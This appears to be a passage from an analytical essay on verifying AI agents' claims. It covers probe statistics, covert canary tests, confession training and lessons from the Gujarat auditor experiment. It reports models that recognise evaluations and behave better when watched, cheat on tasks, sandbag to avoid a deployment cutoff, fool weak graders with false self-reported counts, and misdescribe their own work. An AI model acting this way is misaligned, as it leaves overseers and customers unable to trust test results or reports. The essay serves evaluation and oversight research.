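A tester who finds nothing can reverse the calculation to get an upper bound on q. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which n probes would all come back clean only 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 150 clean probes, the bound is about 2%, so the agent could still be mishandling up to eight of the accounting firm's 400 payroll files. After 12 clean probes, the bound is 22%, or 88 files.

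Small tests are more useful for deterring vendors than for reassuring a customer. Suppose a registry lists 50 vendors that each break their claims in 2% of tasks, and it can run 600 probes. If it sends 12 to each vendor, each has a 21.5% chance of exposure, just above the 20% at which the payroll vendor's false claim stops being profitable. If it sends 150 to each of four vendors chosen at random, a vendor's chance of exposure is only 7.6%, because 46 of the 50 are not tested. A registry that wants to deter false claims should therefore spread its probes widely. The accounting firm should concentrate its probes on the vendor it is about to hire.

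These figures assume that the tester recognises every violation. If the tester notices only half of them, the chance that 150 probes will catch a fault that occurs 2% of the time falls from 95% to 78%. If the violation is a hidden tool call and the tester sees only text, no number of probes will reveal it.

The formula also assumes that the probes are independent and resemble the tasks customers send. A hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a few different questions. If the payroll agent leaks only scanned payslips and the tester uploads only digital ones, the test will never detect the leak.

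Near-miss probes make a small test more likely to catch a false claim. Suppose an agent breaks its claim in 10% of near misses but only 0.5% of ordinary tasks. Twelve near-miss probes would have a 72% chance of catching at least one violation, compared with 6% for twelve ordinary tasks. But the failure rate on near misses would greatly overstate the rate in everyday use, so estimating the everyday rate requires a separate sample of ordinary tasks.

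### Tests that the agent can recognise

A vendor that knows when a test will happen can prepare for it, for example by switching to a better model that day. Unannounced tests prevent this only if the vendor can't identify the tester. A tester who always uses the same account or the same sample payslips soon becomes easy to recognise.

The language model may also recognise a test without the vendor's help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

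That figure does not show that the model can tell tests from real work. If it had the same suspicion in 96% of real tasks, the suspicion would not indicate whether a task was a test, and the model might behave the same way in both settings. To find out whether test results are misleading, researchers have to compare a model's behaviour when it thinks it is being tested with its behaviour when it does not.

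Anthropic has published part of that evidence. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the company's audits, in which a judge used readouts of the model's internal states. The judge connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

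A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat at least once in five runs is 87% without the line, but only 30% with it. These results come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them tentative.

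In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Its success rate moved substantially in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

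The two findings may be compatible, because the line peralice added also gave a hint about what the benchmark measured. If so, testers should take more care to hide a test's purpose than its existence. Asking a weather agent to schedule a meeting has no obvious purpose except as a test, whereas a real customer could ask about snow in Boston. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that test awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to near the American level.

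Test results also stop applying when the agent changes. If a tester sends 12 probes a month for a year and the agent passes all 144, the upper bound on q is about 2%. But if the vendor updates the agent every month, only the latest 12 probes tested the current version, and the bound for that version is 22%. Quarterly testing, as under AIUC-1, leaves customers without results for any version that is released and replaced between two tests. A tester could retest after each announced update and also send a few probes every week to catch unannounced updates.

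### Covert tests in the SwarmScore draft

*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) is a detailed proposal for covertly testing agents in marketplaces. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, a marketplace company, and submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft, which expired in September 2026. Agents can score up to 1,000 points, including 100 for safety. The safety points depend on "canary" tests, which use prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. An agent passes if it refuses.

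The marketplace would run these tests in separate sessions at its own expense, so no customer's work is at risk. Each session would begin with three to five turns of ordinary conversation before the test prompt, to make it look real. Each month the marketplace would retire the most heavily used tenth of its prompts and add 10 to 15 new variants, so that vendors could not train their agents on a fixed list. An agent's score would be provisional for 30 days after a major update to its underlying language model.

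Vendors would know that tests take place but not which sessions are tests. A vendor could still identify the tests if it can distinguish sessions the marketplace pays for from those with real customers. Stone also anticipates that a vendor might avoid testing by spreading its work over many agents, each too small to qualify for testing, so the marketplace would count activity across all of a vendor's agents.

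The scores would be less precise than they look. An agent would need only ten tests in 90 days to receive a score. If it passed all ten, it would score 100 out of 100, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 26%. Stone's worked example also miscalculates a score. It gives an agent 75 points after 12 tests because it divides the agent's 9.0 weighted points by the number of tests. The draft's formula divides them by the maximum possible weighted points, 10.1, which gives 89.

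Stone's draft would require marketplaces to show the date of the prompt library with the result and would bar them from calling an agent "Safety Certified". Stone also assumes that agents with higher safety scores will cause fewer real incidents, and lists this assumption as untested. If it is wrong, vendors will only learn to make their agents refuse canary prompts.

### Asking the agent to confess

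Testers would need fewer probes if agents reported their own violations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to do this. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a "confession". The model then lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

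During training, a separate model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score never affected the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated could keep its reward for the answer and earn another by admitting it had cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, although the counts were wrong. These self-declared counts helped the answer get past the grader, a weaker model that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement. When OpenAI deliberately trained both the answers and the confessions against this weak grader, the grader became worse at detecting violations in the answers, while the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its violations.

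In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might earn more reward by confessing honestly, even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it cheats. When it has to confess, denying the cheating might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily verify it. If the grader accepts the admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than denying it. This argument is weaker for a confession that reports no problems, because checking it can be as hard as checking the original work.

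Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of runs on average. That is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to admit is higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half the runs, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them. OpenAI found that most of these failures to admit a violation occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

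Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, the model was more likely to list its misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. But results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it had done so to stay below the limit, a motive that could matter more to a customer than the wrong answers.

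The researchers also asked another model to detect specific influences on an answer, such as a hint. In many cases, it did worse with the confession than with the original model's written reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. They note that a model might honestly answer the questions people ask it without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about.

The payroll agent's confession could reveal that the model had used the wrong tool, but not that the vendor's server keeps a copy of every file, unless the model had access to that information. The accounting firm also can't be sure that a remote agent's confession comes from a model trained this way, since the vendor controls what the agent returns. Models without such training can misreport their own work. On closer inspection, peralice found that some of Fable 5.2's solutions contained different numbers from the ones the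 model had described.

If registries punished vendors for what their agents confessed, vendors who lost customers as a result would also have a reason to train their agents to confess less. Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because that favours dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones. Confessions therefore seem more useful to a developer looking for faults in its own agents than to a customer choosing between vendors.

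### Auditors in Gujarat

Someone outside the vendor therefore has to do the testing, and that person may also have reasons to be lenient. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factory audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, a court order had required the state's most polluting plants to submit an independent audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

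Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest one cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the required measurements. Both plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules, with four changes:

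1. *Assignment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace the auditor.
2. *Payment.* A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability, but nobody announced the visits.
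4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how honest audits were under the old rules, the researchers sent back-checkers to some of the other plants. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust in boiler smoke, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checkers found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Of the back-checkers' readings, 19% fell in that range.

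The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest firms joining the scheme. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks of the same group of plants.

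About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues suggest that plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports and act on them.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues give some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy had a separate effect. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because back-checks alone would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and higher pay alone might make false reports more profitable.

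### Choosing and paying testers of agents

Agent vendors that want a certificate can usually choose their auditor, as Gujarat's plants could under the old rules. The Gujarat experiment suggests that vendors should no longer choose their auditor, even if they still pay for the audit.

A registry, for example, could charge every vendor a fixed listing fee, pool the money and assign testers at random. It would pay them the same amount whatever they found, and enough to cover a proper test. The Gujarat experiment did not test this way of raising money, because the researchers funded the pool themselves. But a tester's incentives should be the same wherever the money comes from, as long as no vendor can reduce or withhold the payment. The cost need not exclude small vendors. Stone estimates that grading one canary test would cost one or two cents, so grading 150 would cost at most $3, plus the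 cost of running the agent and writing realistic tasks.

Back-checks would also carry over, and repeating one test in five would add roughly a fifth to the cost. They are easier for software than for smoke in one respect, because a second tester can probe the same version of an agent. A single different answer would prove little, since language models often respond differently to the same request. But suppose one tester reports no violations in 150 probes and another finds five in 30 similar ones. Even if the true rate were 2%, the highest plausible rate given the first tester's report, five or more violations in 30 probes would occur only about three times in 10,000. The registry would then have good reason to examine how the first tester worked, after making sure that the vendor had not changed the agent between tests.

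Ending payment from the vendor is not enough if the vendor still controls access or publication. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, they also made small changes after the company's comments, but changed no conclusions. There is no sign that either arrangement hid a problem, but readers have to take that partly on trust. Auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, submitted their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant.

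It also matters who runs the pool. If a marketplace funds its own tests, as Stone proposes, vendors cannot choose lenient testers, but the marketplace may be reluctant to remove a popular agent that brings in business. Firms that use agents bear the losses that agents cause, so they have a better reason to want strict tests. But each firm would prefer that others pay, which is an argument for a compulsory fee. An insurer that covers those losses or a public regulator could also run the pool.

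Whoever runs the spot checks must be willing to act on the results. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. A registry could remove an agent or publish its failed tests. If vendors expect neither, more truthful testing will inform the customers who read the results but give vendors little reason to change their agents.
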